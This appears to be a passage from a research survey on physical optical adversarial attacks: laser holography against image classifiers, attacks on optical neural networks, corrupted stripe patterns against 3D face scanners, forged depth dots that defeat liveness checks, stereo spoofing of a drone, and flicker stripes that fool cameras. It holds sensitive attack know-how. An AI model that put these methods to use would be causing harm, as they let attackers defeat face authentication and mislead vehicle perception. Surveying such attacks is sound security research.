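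Christopher, Gordon and Wilkinson (2020), in *Benchmarking the Gerchberg-Saxton Algorithm*, ran the algorithm on six standard test images. The error stopped falling after about ten iterations. A panel with continuous phase did less than 1% better than one with 64 phase levels. With only two levels, the algorithm did not converge. It often cycled through ten or more patterns, and the error varied by up to 9% within the cycle.

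The algorithm also tends to settle on a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists. In *Generalized Optics-Free Cross-Correlation Ghost Imaging via Holographic Projection*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2026) restarted the algorithm 10,000 times to get different solutions for the same target.

The projected pictures were grainy because light from neighbouring points interferes. An evenly lit square came out speckled, but a target with only 0.1% of its pixels lit came out much closer to the design. A laser is therefore better at projecting scattered points than the smooth, coloured patterns that OPAD computes.

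### The undiffracted spot and the twin image

Some light leaves the panel without the intended delay. Cerioni, Trezzi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Order Diffraction Suppression in Full Field-of-View Computer Generated Holography*, attribute this to the gaps between pixels, which don't respond to the control signal, and to imperfect anti-reflection coatings. This light forms a bright spot at the centre of the picture. In their test with a pattern of points, the spot was about as bright as the points, so a classifier would receive one extra point in a place the attacker did not choose.

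The most common remedy is to block the spot, but this takes extra lenses and leaves a dark hole in the picture. Moving the picture to one side of the spot makes the usable area smaller and wastes light. Cerioni and colleagues instead cancel the spot by sending some of the laser light to the same place with equal strength and opposite phase. They find the right delay for each part of the panel by photographing the result under a series of trial delays. This removed up to 99% of the spot's brightness, but also about 7% of the light in the picture. After they adjusted its strength, the same correction worked for a different picture. Moving the picture is probably good enough for an attacker, who can let the spot fall beside the object.

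The twin image comes from panels that cannot set the phase freely. A micromirror device only switches light on and off, so the attacker has to encode the phase as brightness, for instance as

cos φ = ½ exp(jφ) + ½ exp(−jφ)

The first term produces the wanted picture, and the second produces a copy of it rotated 180 degrees about the central spot. Each point that the attacker places on the object therefore has a twin on the opposite side of the spot, where it may make the wanted label less likely. Christopher and colleagues show that panels with only two phase levels have the same symmetry. A panel that covers the full phase cycle in small steps need not produce a twin.

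### The Penn State laser attack

Researchers at Penn State used holographic laser projection to attack image classifiers in *Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* (2025). They split the task into choosing the points of light and projecting them.

Their Wavelength-Specific Map Attack chooses the points. It extends the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, an older digital method that changes only a few pixels. For each pixel value xᵢ and target label t, the older method computes

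Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

where Fⱼ is the classifier's output for label j and the sum runs over every label except t. The score counts only if raising xᵢ increases the output for the target and lowers the combined output for the other labels. Otherwise it is zero. The method changes the values with the highest scores, computes the scores again, and repeats until the classifier gives the target label.

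A digital attacker can raise the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately. A laser has one colour, so it raises all three in a fixed proportion. A pixel that would help only by becoming bluer is of no use to someone with a red laser. The Wavelength-Specific Map Attack therefore takes the laser's wavelength into account when it places the points. The published abstract does not give the formula, but a simple version would add up the three derivatives, each weighted by the camera's response to the laser:

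∂F/∂p = r_R ∂F/∂R + r_G ∂F/∂G + r_B ∂F/∂B

where p is the laser power at that pixel and r_R, r_G and r_B are the camera's responses. The attack can also start from other gradient-based maps of the pixels that matter to a classifier's decision.

The second method, Neural Beam Fooling, uses the Gerchberg-Saxton algorithm to turn the chosen points into a pattern for a spatial light modulator. It includes an "adaptive filtering step" to suppress the twin image, but the abstract does not explain how this step works. The abstract also mentions a micromirror device. If that device displays the hologram, the twin would be as bright as the wanted pattern, so the filter would be essential. One possible filter is a screen that blocks one side of the central spot, which would remove the twin if all the wanted points lie on the other side.

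A student poster from the same university, Marcinkevage's *Using Fourier Optics to Perform Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers*, shows how the parts fit together. The method first projects a known layout of laser points to work out how positions in the laser's view correspond to positions in the camera's view. It then computes the best places for the points from the classifier's gradients and runs Gerchberg-Saxton. In simulation, the added points made a classifier label a tench, a freshwater fish, as a bullfrog. On the optical equipment, Marcinkevage reports an unsolved problem with "ghost beams", a fainter mirror image of the wanted pattern, and blames the algorithm for not allowing for asymmetry. The panel is at least as likely a cause, because Gerchberg-Saxton handles asymmetric pictures well when the panel can produce every phase accurately.

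According to the abstract of *Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers*, sparse perturbations physically projected "under varying conditions" caused targeted errors in real camera systems. The abstract does not give the success rate, the number of objects tested, the classifiers attacked, or the laser's power and distance. It therefore supports the claim that such an attack is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often the attack works.

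The abstract also mentions no comparison with randomly placed laser points. Even a plain laser beam across an object can make a classifier choose a lighting-related label, such as "candle", so success with such a target label would be weak evidence that the placement of the points matters.

### Diffractive networks and their phase

Some experimental classifiers compute with laser light. In a diffractive neural network, the light carries the input image through a series of panels or plates, and each pixel on them delays the light by an amount set during training. The light spreads out between layers, so each pixel sends light to many pixels in the next layer, much as units in an ordinary neural network connect to the next layer. A detector at the end has one region for each label, and the network's output is the label whose region is brightest.

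Unlike an ordinary camera, a diffractive network uses the light's phase, which determines where the waves reinforce one another. An attacker could multiply the light at each input pixel by exp(jφ), which shifts its phase. A pixel of amplitude a would keep its brightness, since |a exp(jφ)|² = a², so a photograph of the input would show no change. The light may still end up in a different region of the detector.

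Li and Yu, in *Late Breaking Results*, a short paper from a 2021 conference on design automation, made the first attempt at such an attack. They adapted the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x holds a complex number for each pixel, with the image in the real part and zero in the imaginary part. The gradient is also complex, so Li and Yu could use its real part, its imaginary part or both. They call the resulting attacks the amplitude, phase and complex-domain attacks. They then clip the real parts to between 0 and 1 and the imaginary parts to between 0 and π.

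Li and Yu tested the attacks on a three-layer network that read handwritten digits with 95.4% accuracy. At ε = 0.1, all three attacks reduced accuracy to roughly 20%. The phase attack was the least effective at small ε. They attribute this to the lack of any phase in the original images, which meant the network had never learned to treat phase as a feature.

Making ε much larger weakened the attacks. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

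| Attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | 28.0% | 51.3% | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| Amplitude | 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Complex-domain | 60.8% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 63.7% |

Li and Yu attribute this to the cut-off, which removes more of the perturbation as ε grows. Another likely reason is that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so one large step in its direction may overshoot.

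The "phase attack" also changes brightness, however. Adding an imaginary part ε to a pixel of strength a gives a brightness of a² + ε². With ε = 0.1, a white pixel becomes 1% brighter and its phase shifts by about 0.1 radian, which is close to a pure phase change. A black pixel goes from no light to 1% of full brightness. Most of a handwritten digit's image is black background, so much of the perturbation may be faint added light. At the upper limit of ε = π, a black pixel would be almost ten times as bright as an unaltered white one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an attack on phase alone would work.

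For a physical version of the attack, Li and Yu suggest laying a thin transparent film of varying thickness over the input, but they did not make one. A film delays light by 2π(n − 1)d/λ radians, where d is its thickness, n its refractive index and λ the wavelength. For green laser light at 532 nm and a film with n = 1.5, a delay of 0.1 radian requires about 17 nm of extra thickness. Such a film could shift the phase of the bright strokes, but it could not add light to the black background, as the simulated attack does.

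The film would also have to lie in the laser beam, either on an object that the laser lights directly or on the input panel inside the machine. If a camera photographs the object and a panel shows the photograph to the network, the phase from the film is lost at the camera.

### A test on optical hardware

In *Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network*, Chen, Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) built a diffractive network and attacked it. They sent a green laser through four liquid-crystal panels in a row, one for the input image and three for the network's layers. They measured how each panel changed the strength and phase of the light and used those measurements to train the network on a computer. Without an attack, the simulation and the hardware both classified 95% of images correctly.

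The input panel showed only black and white, so the attack could not make small changes. Chen and colleagues used the real part of the gradient to decide which pixels to flip, and protected the white strokes of the digit so that people could still read it. The resulting attack added white specks to the background. When the network was distinguishing the digits 1, 2 and 7, accuracy fell from 98% to 44%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. For five other sets of three digits, accuracy after the attack ranged from 41% to 81%. For pictures of trousers, pullovers and sneakers, accuracy fell from 97% to 72%, with nearly all of the loss on sneakers.

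Chen and colleagues show individual examples from the optical bench. Attacked images of a 1 and a 7 each sent most of their light to the region for 2, as the simulation had predicted. An attacked sneaker sent less light to its own region, but in some cases that region stayed the brightest, so the label didn't change. White specks on a black background are easy to see. The team left attacks aimed mainly at phase for future work, and there appears to be no published physical test of a pure phase attack on a diffractive network.

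### Interferometer meshes and attacks on the hardware

Other optical networks guide light through a chip. Their basic part is the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, which splits light between two paths, delays the light in one, and recombines the two. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of the two outputs. A mesh of these interferometers can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix, the main operation in any neural network.

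Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, used such a mesh as a linear classifier. It multiplies the 784 pixel values of an image by ten rows of weights, one for each label, and the largest of the ten results decides the label. Their attack lowers the result for the correct label k, raises the result for the runner-up l, and penalises changes to the image. In effect, it minimises

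(w_k − w_l) · x′ + γ|x′ − x|²

where x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, w_k and w_l are the two rows of weights, and γ sets the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

x′ = x + (w_l − w_k) / 2γ

The perturbation is the same for every image with the same correct label and runner-up, so an attacker could compute it once for each pair of labels and reuse it.

Jiao and colleagues attacked 200 correctly classified images from each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of fashion items. The classifier mislabelled 84% of the digits and 88% of the fashion items. When they tried to make it assign each image each of the nine other labels, 61.87% of attempts succeeded for digits and 50% for fashion items. They halved γ for this harder task, which doubles the perturbation for a given pair of labels.

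The attack by Jiao and colleagues changes pixel brightness and would work equally well on an electronic computer with the same weights, so the results have little to do with light. They report no measurements on a chip. Their formula also allows negative pixel values, which no light source can produce, and they describe no step to prevent this.

More recent work on the security of optical networks covers the hardware and its stored weights. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) proposes a defence against attackers who flip individual bits of a photonic processor's weights. The defence needs less than 3% extra memory. *PrometheusFree* (2024) is about detecting attackers who use a laser to cause faults in an optical network while it runs.

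Small errors in the optics could do harm even without an attacker. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated networks that use lenses and phase masks to solve physics problems such as fluid flow. They varied 32 settings, including mask alignment and focus, within tolerances a manufacturer might allow. For each of 120 trained networks, they compared random settings with settings found by a search for the largest error. The search always found a larger error than any of 1,000 random trials did. That error was 1.08 to 3.10 times the largest in the first 200 trials.

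Roy and colleagues studied manufacturing variation and did not model an attacker. But an attacker who could tamper with such a machine's alignment could run the same kind of search, and might cause large errors while keeping every part within its specification.

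## Corrupting the stripe patterns that 3D scanners measure

When an attacker disturbs a structured-light scanner's stripes, the face recogniser receives a false shape. The size of the error depends on how the scanner calculates depth from the stripes.

### From stripes to depth

For each camera pixel, the scanner must identify which projector column lit the spot that the pixel records. It projects shifted stripes because the fringe phase does not depend on how dark the skin is. If each column had its own brightness instead, dark skin under a bright column would look the same as pale skin under a dim one.

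The scanner needs at least three photographs to find the phase, as *Absolute Depth Measurement Using Multiphase Normalized Cross-Correlation for Precise Optical Profilometry* points out, because the average brightness A, the stripe strength B and the phase φ are all unknown at each pixel. With N photographs, numbered n = 0 to N − 1, a shift of 1/N of a cycle each time and a brightness of Iₙ in photograph n, it computes

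φ = arctan(S / C)

S = Σ Iₙ sin(2πn/N)

C = Σ Iₙ cos(2πn/N)

*Fringe pattern analysis using deep learning* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the two sums as S = (N/2) B sin φ and C = (N/2) B cos φ. A drops out of both because sines and cosines spaced evenly around a full cycle add up to zero. Dividing S by C removes B, and the signs of S and C show which quarter of the cycle the phase is in. The four-photograph formula given earlier is the case N = 4, with the shifts counted in the opposite direction.

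The black-and-white patterns that number the stripes usually form a Gray code. Each spot is light or dark in each pattern, so four patterns are enough to label 16 stripes, according to *Out-of-Focus Projector Calibration Method with Distortion Correction on the Projection Plane*. The method resists noise because the codes of neighbouring stripes differ in only one pattern, according to *Three-dimensional shape and deformation measurement on complex structure parts*. A misreading at the border between two stripes can therefore only swap one for the other.

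Adding 2π for each complete stripe gives the absolute phase φₐ. In *Modeling the measurement precision of Fringe Projection Profilometry*, the relation between this phase and the projector column u is

φₐ = 2πu / T

where T is the width of one stripe in projector pixels.

The last step is triangulation. If the projector and camera point in parallel directions, the depth is

z = f b / d

where b is the distance between them (the baseline), f is the focal length in pixels, and d is the offset between the projector column and the matching camera column. A small error Δu in the projector column changes the depth by about

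Δz ≈ z² Δu / (f b)

An illustration with round numbers shows the scale. A projector line of 1,600 pixels carries 16 stripes, so each stripe is 100 pixels wide. A phase error of 0.1 radian moves the matched column by

0.1 × 100 / 2π ≈ 1.6 pixels

For a face 1.5 m away, a baseline of 0.2 m and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the depth changes by

1.5² × 1.6 / (2,000 × 0.2) ≈ 0.009 m

or 9 mm, a good part of the height of a nose. With 160 stripes instead of 16, the same phase error would shift the depth by only 0.9 mm. Misnumbering a stripe does far more damage. In the 16-stripe example, an error of one whole stripe would place the point at about 1.1 m or 2.4 m, well away from the face.

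### Steady light and the number of photographs

The arctangent formula limits what an attacker can do with a second projector. If the attacker shines a fixed pattern on the face during the scan, the pattern adds the same amount of light to a given pixel in every photograph, even if it is bright on one cheek and dark on the other. The added light therefore cancels along with A, and the computed shape stays the same unless the camera saturates.

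A scanner that takes only one photograph has no such protection. Suppose A is 100, B is 50 and the phase is a quarter of a cycle at some pixel, so the recorded brightness is 100. If an attacker adds 5 grey levels and the software still assumes the same A and B, it solves 105 = 100 + 50 cos φ and gets a phase that is 0.1 radian too low, which is the 9 mm error in the example above. The same 5 levels would have no effect on a scanner that takes four shifted photographs.

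Some scanners use a single photograph because people and machines move between photographs. Feng and colleagues built one from two neural networks. The first estimates the background A from the stripe image, and the second estimates S and C for the ordinary arctangent formula. They trained the networks on 960 stripe images, using the results of a 12-photograph scan as the correct answers. On a scene with two plaster figures, the average phase error was 0.08 radian, compared with 0.21 for the older Fourier-transform method.

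An attack that shifts the phase by 0.1 radian therefore adds an error hardly larger than the one such a scanner already makes. But Feng and colleagues used fine stripes, with a spatial frequency of 160, so a phase error of this size causes a much smaller depth error than it would with 16 stripes.

A network that reads stripes also takes neighbouring pixels into account, which gives an attacker more to work with than my single-pixel sum suggests.

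*Comprehensive Machine Learning Benchmarking for Fringe Projection Profilometry with Photorealistic Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that removing the stripes behind an object made depth errors 2.8 to 7.3 times larger, because the networks used those stripes as a reference. Light that lands beside a face might therefore also disturb the measurement of the face, although nobody appears to have tried this as an attack. The paper also concludes that networks that estimate depth directly from one stripe image, without computing a phase, are fundamentally limited, and it recommends combining learned parts with the phase formula, as Feng and colleagues do.

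### Phase shifting: rewriting the scanner's own stripes

Li and colleagues introduced both attacks described here in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*. They designed the phase shifting attack for scanners that take several photographs. The attacker controls the scanner's own projector and moves small parts of the stripes sideways by the same amount in every pattern. The shift changes φ itself, so it does not cancel, and the scanner computes an ordinary phase that belongs to the wrong projector column.

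To choose the shifts, the attacker needs to know how a small change in the stripes would affect the recogniser's output. Rounding gets in the way. The scanner matches each camera pixel to a whole-numbered projector column, and a tiny change in phase usually leaves that number the same, so the gradient is zero. Li and colleagues therefore replace the scanner's reconstruction with a differentiable version. They treat the absolute phase as a continuous quantity throughout the search and round only at the end:

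u = round(w φₐ / (2π nₛ))

where w is the width of the projected image and nₛ is the number of stripes. The rounding also limits how finely the attacker can set the depth. In the 16-stripe example, one projector pixel corresponds to about 5.6 mm.

The search starts from a scan of the real face and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the 3D points from the current phase map.
2. Find the direction in which moving each point would most help the attack.
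3. Set the sideways parts of that movement to zero, leaving only the change in depth as the camera sees it.
4. Convert the change in depth into a change in phase and update the phase map.
5. Limit the total change to one stripe in either direction, because the scanner may otherwise assign the point to the wrong stripe.

Step 3 is needed because each camera pixel receives light along a fixed line. A false projector column can move the point nearer or farther along that line but can't move it to another pixel. Treating this movement as purely a change in depth is slightly inexact away from the centre of the view. For a point 8 cm from the centre at a distance of 1.5 m, a 9 mm change in depth also shifts the point sideways by about half a millimetre.

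Within these limits, the attacker can put points in empty air, whereas an attacker who uses a 3D-printed object can only put them next to a surface.

The quantity that the search minimises is

l_adv + λ · Sen · |φₐ′ − φₐ|

summed over the phase map, where φₐ′ is the altered phase. The second term keeps the change small, and its use of absolute values favours altering a few points over altering many slightly. Sen is a set of weights that makes changes costlier near the centre of the face and in flat areas, where Li and colleagues expect people to notice them more. They find a suitable λ by repeated halving of a range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵.

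The first term is the adversarial loss:

l_adv = average over T of l(M(N(T(h(φₐ′)))))

From the innermost function outward, h converts the phase into 3D points, T randomly rotates and shifts the head, N resamples and rescales the points as a real system would, and M is the recogniser. The loss l is low when M gives the result the attacker wants. Averaging over many random movements favours changes that still work when the person moves. Nguyen and colleagues had done something similar with shifted and rotated photographs, but here the movements are in three dimensions.

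This attack assumes extensive access. Someone who can rewrite a scanner's patterns may also be able to replace its depth readings in software, without using light. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) studies this kind of replacement in systems that verify a location from a photograph and its depth. The attacker estimates the depth from public photographs and inserts it after the sensor takes its reading, so a tamper-resistant sensor does not stop the attack.

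### Phase superposition: adding light from a second projector

Li and colleagues propose phase superposition for an attacker who can't reach the scanner's projector. A second projector shines a computed pattern on the face while the scanner projects its normal stripes. The attack targets Feng and colleagues' network, which uses a single photograph. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a fixed pattern would cancel out in a scanner that takes several shifted photographs.

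The attacker has to predict how the face will look under both projectors. Li and colleagues use the Lambertian model, which treats skin as a perfectly matt surface:

I = a n · (s₁ + s₂)

Here a is the share of light the skin reflects, n is the direction the skin faces, and s₁ and s₂ are the light from the scanner's projector and the attacker's. Because of the dot product, skin receives the most light from a projector when facing it squarely and none when edge-on to it. An existing network, SfSNet, estimates a and n from a single photograph of the face.

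Real skin scatters some light beneath its surface, which softens fine patterns. Li and colleagues mention this difficulty, but the Lambertian model omits both this scattering and the shine of oily skin. They do correct for the projector's nonlinear output, which follows an S-shaped curve.

A renderer then produces the stripe image that the camera would record. Feng and colleagues' network turns this image into a phase map, the reconstruction step turns the phase map into 3D points, and the recogniser labels them. Every stage is differentiable, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust the projected pattern directly according to its effect on the label. The loss also penalises the distance between the false shape and the true one, because a shape that no longer resembles a face would be of little use.

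### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues trained recognisers on three collections of 3D faces, with 105, 52 and more than 400 people, and added ten people they had scanned with their own equipment. They attacked five recognisers that work on sets of 3D points: PointNet, two versions of PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet. In the impersonation attacks, they picked the target person at random.

They compared phase shifting with four earlier attacks on 3D points, which differ mainly in how they keep the change small. C&W limits the straight-line distance that points move, 3DAdv limits the distance between the original and altered point sets, KNNAdv keeps points close to their neighbours so that a 3D printer could produce the shape, and GeoA3 preserves the surface's curvature. The table gives averages over the five recognisers. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the true and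 false shapes, multiplied by ten as in the paper.

| Attack | Dodging success | Dodging error | Impersonation success | Impersonation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 92% | 0.37 | 44% | 0.79 |
| 3DAdv | 87% | 0.28 | 44% | 0.64 |
| KNNAdv | 84% | 0.17 | 36% | 0.48 |
| GeoA3 | 86% | 0.14 | 31% | 0.45 |
| Phase shifting | 96% | 0.11 | 47% | 0.35 |

The paper's text gives the dodging average as 95%, one percentage point below the average of its own figures. Phase shifting has only a small advantage in success rate, but it causes the least distortion, even though it can move points only in depth. Li and colleagues attribute the low distortion to the small number of points their attack changes.

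The averages include weaker results against PointNet++. Impersonation by phase shifting succeeded 62% of the time against PointNet but only 37% and 26% against the two versions of PointNet++. C&W, 3DAdv and KNNAdv all did better on both versions. Li and colleagues suggest that KNNAdv's clusters of points survive better when PointNet++ thins out its input, but that doesn't explain why C&W and 3DAdv also did better.

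In a separate test, Li and colleagues started with a basic attack whose only constraint was to keep the phase change small, then added the restriction to depth, the rescaling step and the random head movements. Together, these additions raised impersonation success by 20% to 34%, depending on the recogniser, and dodging success by 27%. The random movements slightly increased the distortion but kept the target's score steadier when the head turned by up to 40 degrees.

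Some of the errors behind the 95% dodging rate might come from general damage to the shape. The recognisers choose one person from a fixed list, so any wrong name counts as success, and the comparison includes no randomly shifted stripes of equal strength. General damage is less of a concern for impersonation, because random errors would seldom produce one chosen name out of hundreds.

Attacks computed for one recogniser worked much less well on another. Li and colleagues tested this for dodging, or avoiding recognition, with every pairing of the five recognisers. The success rate on the recogniser the attack wasn't computed for ranged from 17% to 54% and averaged 32%, compared with an average of 18% for C&W. They credit the random head movements for part of the improvement. An attacker who doesn't know the recogniser would still fail about two times in three, even at dodging, which is the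 easier task.

### The test on ten people

For the physical test, Li and colleagues built a scanner from a camera and home projectors and placed ten people about 1.5 m away. Both attacks reached success rates of 90% for dodging and 40% for impersonation.

With only ten people, these rates are rough. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and four in ten with a rate from about 12% to 74%. Li and colleagues ran their physical impersonation tests on PointNet, the recogniser most vulnerable to impersonation in simulation, so it is fairer to compare the 40% with PointNet's 62% than with the overall average of 47%. Even that gap could be chance, since a true rate of 62% would produce four or fewer successes in ten about one time in seven.

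The scanner that Li and colleagues attacked projected visible stripes. A phone such as the iPhone X instead projects infrared dots and calculates depth from how far each dot has moved, without using the phase of a stripe pattern. Li and colleagues expect their method to extend to infrared scanners but did not test one. A phone also checks whether a face matches its owner's closely enough, whereas the recognisers in the experiment always picked someone from a list. The experiment shows that altered stripes can mislead a 3D recogniser in a laboratory, but not whether anyone could unlock a phone this way.

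### Forged dots on a commercial depth camera

The closest test on a commercial structured-light camera is in *DepthFake*, where Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) attacked the Orbbec Astra Pro. They made a flat photograph of a face look solid, whereas Li and colleagues aimed to change the measured shape of a real face. Many face-recognition systems use depth for liveness detection, to reject printed photographs.

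The camera projects tens of thousands of infrared dots and compares their positions with a stored picture of the same dots on a flat surface at a known distance. The pattern is fixed, so an attacker can record it from another camera of the same model. Wu and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the victim's facial depth from one photograph. They then moved each dot sideways by

Δx = k (1/d_ref − 1/d)

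where d_ref is the distance of the stored reference surface, d is the depth they wanted the camera to report, and k is a constant that depends on the attacker's projector. They estimated k by comparing dot patterns on flat surfaces at 1,000, 900 and 800 mm. Finally, they projected the altered dots onto a printed photograph of the victim with an infrared projector.

Some systems also check the colour image for signs of a photograph. To pass that check, Wu and colleagues added small white squares to the print and kept each one that raised the system's liveness score. Unlike forging the depth, this step requires ink and access to the score.

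They tested 50 people, 40 from face databases and 10 volunteers, using 1,000 video frames for each. The table shows the success rates against three commercial liveness detectors.

| Detector | Depth check only | Depth and colour checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% |

The average is 79.4% for the depth check alone and about 57% for both checks, although the paper's abstract gives 59.4% for both. Wu and colleagues attribute Baidu's better resistance to its stricter default thresholds. These figures are all per frame, so a system that accepts a person after one passing frame would be easier to fool than the figures imply, and one that requires a long run of passing frames would be harder.

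The attack succeeded in about 61% of frames against a complete access-control device from Baidu, and passed more than six frames in a row. In this test, Wu and colleagues covered the device's own dot projector, so the camera saw only the forged pattern. The attack therefore replaces the scanner's light, whereas in phase superposition two patterns overlap. The attacker also has to be able to touch the device to cover its projector.

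Wu and colleagues report that most commercial systems compare faces using the colour image alone, and that once the photograph had passed the liveness check, it passed the identity check every time. In such a system, a false 3D shape produced by Li and colleagues' attacks might get a real person rejected as a fake, but it could not make the system identify them as someone else.

### Stereo cameras and work since 2024

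Other commercial depth cameras compare the views of two lenses. They use the same formula, z = f b / d, but d is the offset between an object's positions in the left and right pictures. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) attacked such cameras with plain light from two projectors, one aimed at each lens. In each lens's picture, the light from the projector aimed at it looks brighter than the light from the other. The software then matches the brightest spots in the two pictures, although they come from different projectors.

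The geometry of this false match is simple. If the projectors stand a distance s apart and z away from the camera, and their beams cross on the way to the lenses, the false object appears at

z′ = b z / (b + s)

For example, z′ is 0.5 m when the baseline is 10 cm and the projectors are 1.3 m apart at a distance of 7 m. In a second version, the software matches the green spots that form when strong light reflects inside each lens.

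Zhou and colleagues created false depth readings in two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and in a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone. The attack worked from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day. In one daytime test, projectors 7 m from the flying drone made it detect an obstacle at 0.5 m. The false obstacles could stop the drone or push it off course, because its avoidance system overrides the pilot. The attackers needed no access to the drone's software or camera images.

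No published work from 2024 to 2026 appears to attack a commercial structured-light camera by projecting a computed light pattern. The closest recent attacks on commercial depth sensors use other methods.

*DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a printed pattern against the Intel RealSense D435i, a stereo depth camera. A repeated texture looks the same after a shift of one repeat, so the software has several equally good ways to match the left and right images. Scanners use a Gray code to resolve the same kind of ambiguity in their stripes. Simple repetition barely worked, as a stereo network estimated the distance to a repeated pattern 7 m away as 7.1 m. When Xing and colleagues added a grid of gaps between the repeats, the estimate rose to 14.1 m.

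They then optimised the texture and gaps together so that the network would output an offset of zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. A printed sheet of about 0.9 by 1.3 m disrupted the RealSense camera's depth readings, even when they turned the sheet. They show these results as depth images and give no success rate for the camera. Depth errors were smaller with pairs of photographs taken by hand on a phone than in simulation. They attribute this to changes in lighting and imprecise camera positions.

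Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026), in *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, put a hot mirror, which lets visible light through and reflects infrared, in front of a colour camera and an infrared depth sensor. The camera filmed a fake portrait on a monitor through the mirror, while the mirror sent the sensor's infrared light to a cardboard cut-out or mannequin of matching shape. The depth readings were accurate, but they came from a different object from the one in the picture. Scoop, a detector that looks for the flat surface of a screen, found nothing suspicious. With a fake video of a person talking, Ishizue and colleagues sustained this for 318 frames, or about ten seconds.

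## Flicker and infrared light that cameras record and eyes do not

A projected pattern strong enough to mislead a classifier is usually easy to see, as Gnanasambandam and colleagues accepted for OPAD. Attackers can avoid this problem by exploiting two differences between eyes and cameras. People see fast flicker as steady light, while many cameras record it as stripes. Silicon sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which lies just past the red end of the visible spectrum. These attacks vary light in time or colour more than in space. The attacker can use strong contrasts without an obvious pattern on the object, but loses most of a projector's point-by-point control.

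### How a camera turns flicker into stripes

A lamp that switches on and off fast enough looks steady, at its average brightness. The rate at which people stop seeing the flicker is called the flicker fusion threshold. It can reach 50 to 90 Hz (flashes per second), according to *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a more cautious limit of 200 Hz.

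Most phone cameras, and many car cameras, have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. Under a flickering lamp, rows exposed while the lamp is on come out brighter than rows exposed while it is off, so the image has light and dark bands. Photographs of screens often show such bands because many displays control their brightness by flickering, as *RIFLE* (2025) explains.

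The number of bands is the flicker rate multiplied by the time the camera takes to work through its rows. Take a sensor with 1,080 rows, read 30 microseconds (µs) apart, and a lamp that flickers at 700 Hz:

700 × 1,080 × 0.00003 ≈ 23 bands

Each light and dark pair covers about 48 rows. To a person, the lamp looks steady.

The exposure time limits how sharp the bands can be. A row collects light for a time tₑ, so it records the lamp's average over that time:

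g(y) = (1/tₑ) ∫ f(t) dt, from t_y to t_y + tₑ

where f(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t and t_y is the moment at which row y starts its exposure. If the brightness rises and falls as a smooth wave at frequency ν, the average keeps this share of the flicker's contrast:

|sin(πνtₑ) / (πνtₑ)|

With light flickering at 700 Hz, an exposure of 1/2000 s keeps 81% of the flicker's contrast, 1/1000 s keeps 37%, and 1/750 s keeps only 7%. At 1/700 s, every row receives one complete cycle, so the bands vanish. *VDFP* (2026), a paper on removing such bands from video, reports that shorter exposures usually make them worse. Slower flicker remains visible at longer exposures but produces fewer bands; at 90 Hz, only about three would fit in the picture.

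### Striped light on everyday objects

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, were the first to compute such stripes to fool a classifier. They lit objects with a pair of coloured LEDs and described the photograph as

I = I_amb + I_sig · g(y + δ)

where I_amb is the image under the room's own light, I_sig is what the LEDs add at full power, and δ is the offset between the start of the light signal and the start of the photograph. The attacker needs two photographs of the object to compute the signal, one in room light and one with the LEDs fully on as well.

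The signal g depends only on the row, so every stripe has a single colour and spans the full width of the lit area. No signal can produce any shape other than stripes, or change one end of a row without changing the other. The stripes are also translucent, so a printed letter still shows through.

The attacks on a ResNet-101 classifier were white-box and targeted. An attacker can't know when the camera will take its picture, so Sayles and colleagues averaged the loss over random timing offsets. They also varied the viewpoint and the colours that the camera records.

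The stripes could produce only some labels. For each object, Sayles and colleagues first ran a short untargeted attack to see which wrong labels the classifier tended towards. They kept the ten most promising, leaving out near-synonyms such as "cup" for a coffee mug. In simulation, the classifier labelled a mug "perfume" in 99% of trials and "ping-pong ball" in 79%, but labelled a rifle "binoculars" in only 35%. The success rate averaged 79% over the three best targets for each of five objects. These rates are for hand-picked targets, and an attacker who needs a particular label may find that no stripes produce it.

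The physical tests used photographs of a mug, taken from many angles and distances with a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone. Under ordinary light, the classifier labelled the mug correctly every time, with an average confidence of 68%. Under the attack light, it gave the target label "perfume" in 84% of 167 images at an exposure of 1/2000 s, and in 72% of 194 images at 1/750 s, with a signal computed for that exposure. It labelled a second object "whistle" in 79% of images.

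The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 s and weakened as the room light grew brighter relative to the LEDs. No single signal worked across a wide range of room lighting, so Sayles and colleagues computed several and switched between them. They suggest that an attacker might take over a smart bulb to defeat a home security camera or a doorbell with face recognition.

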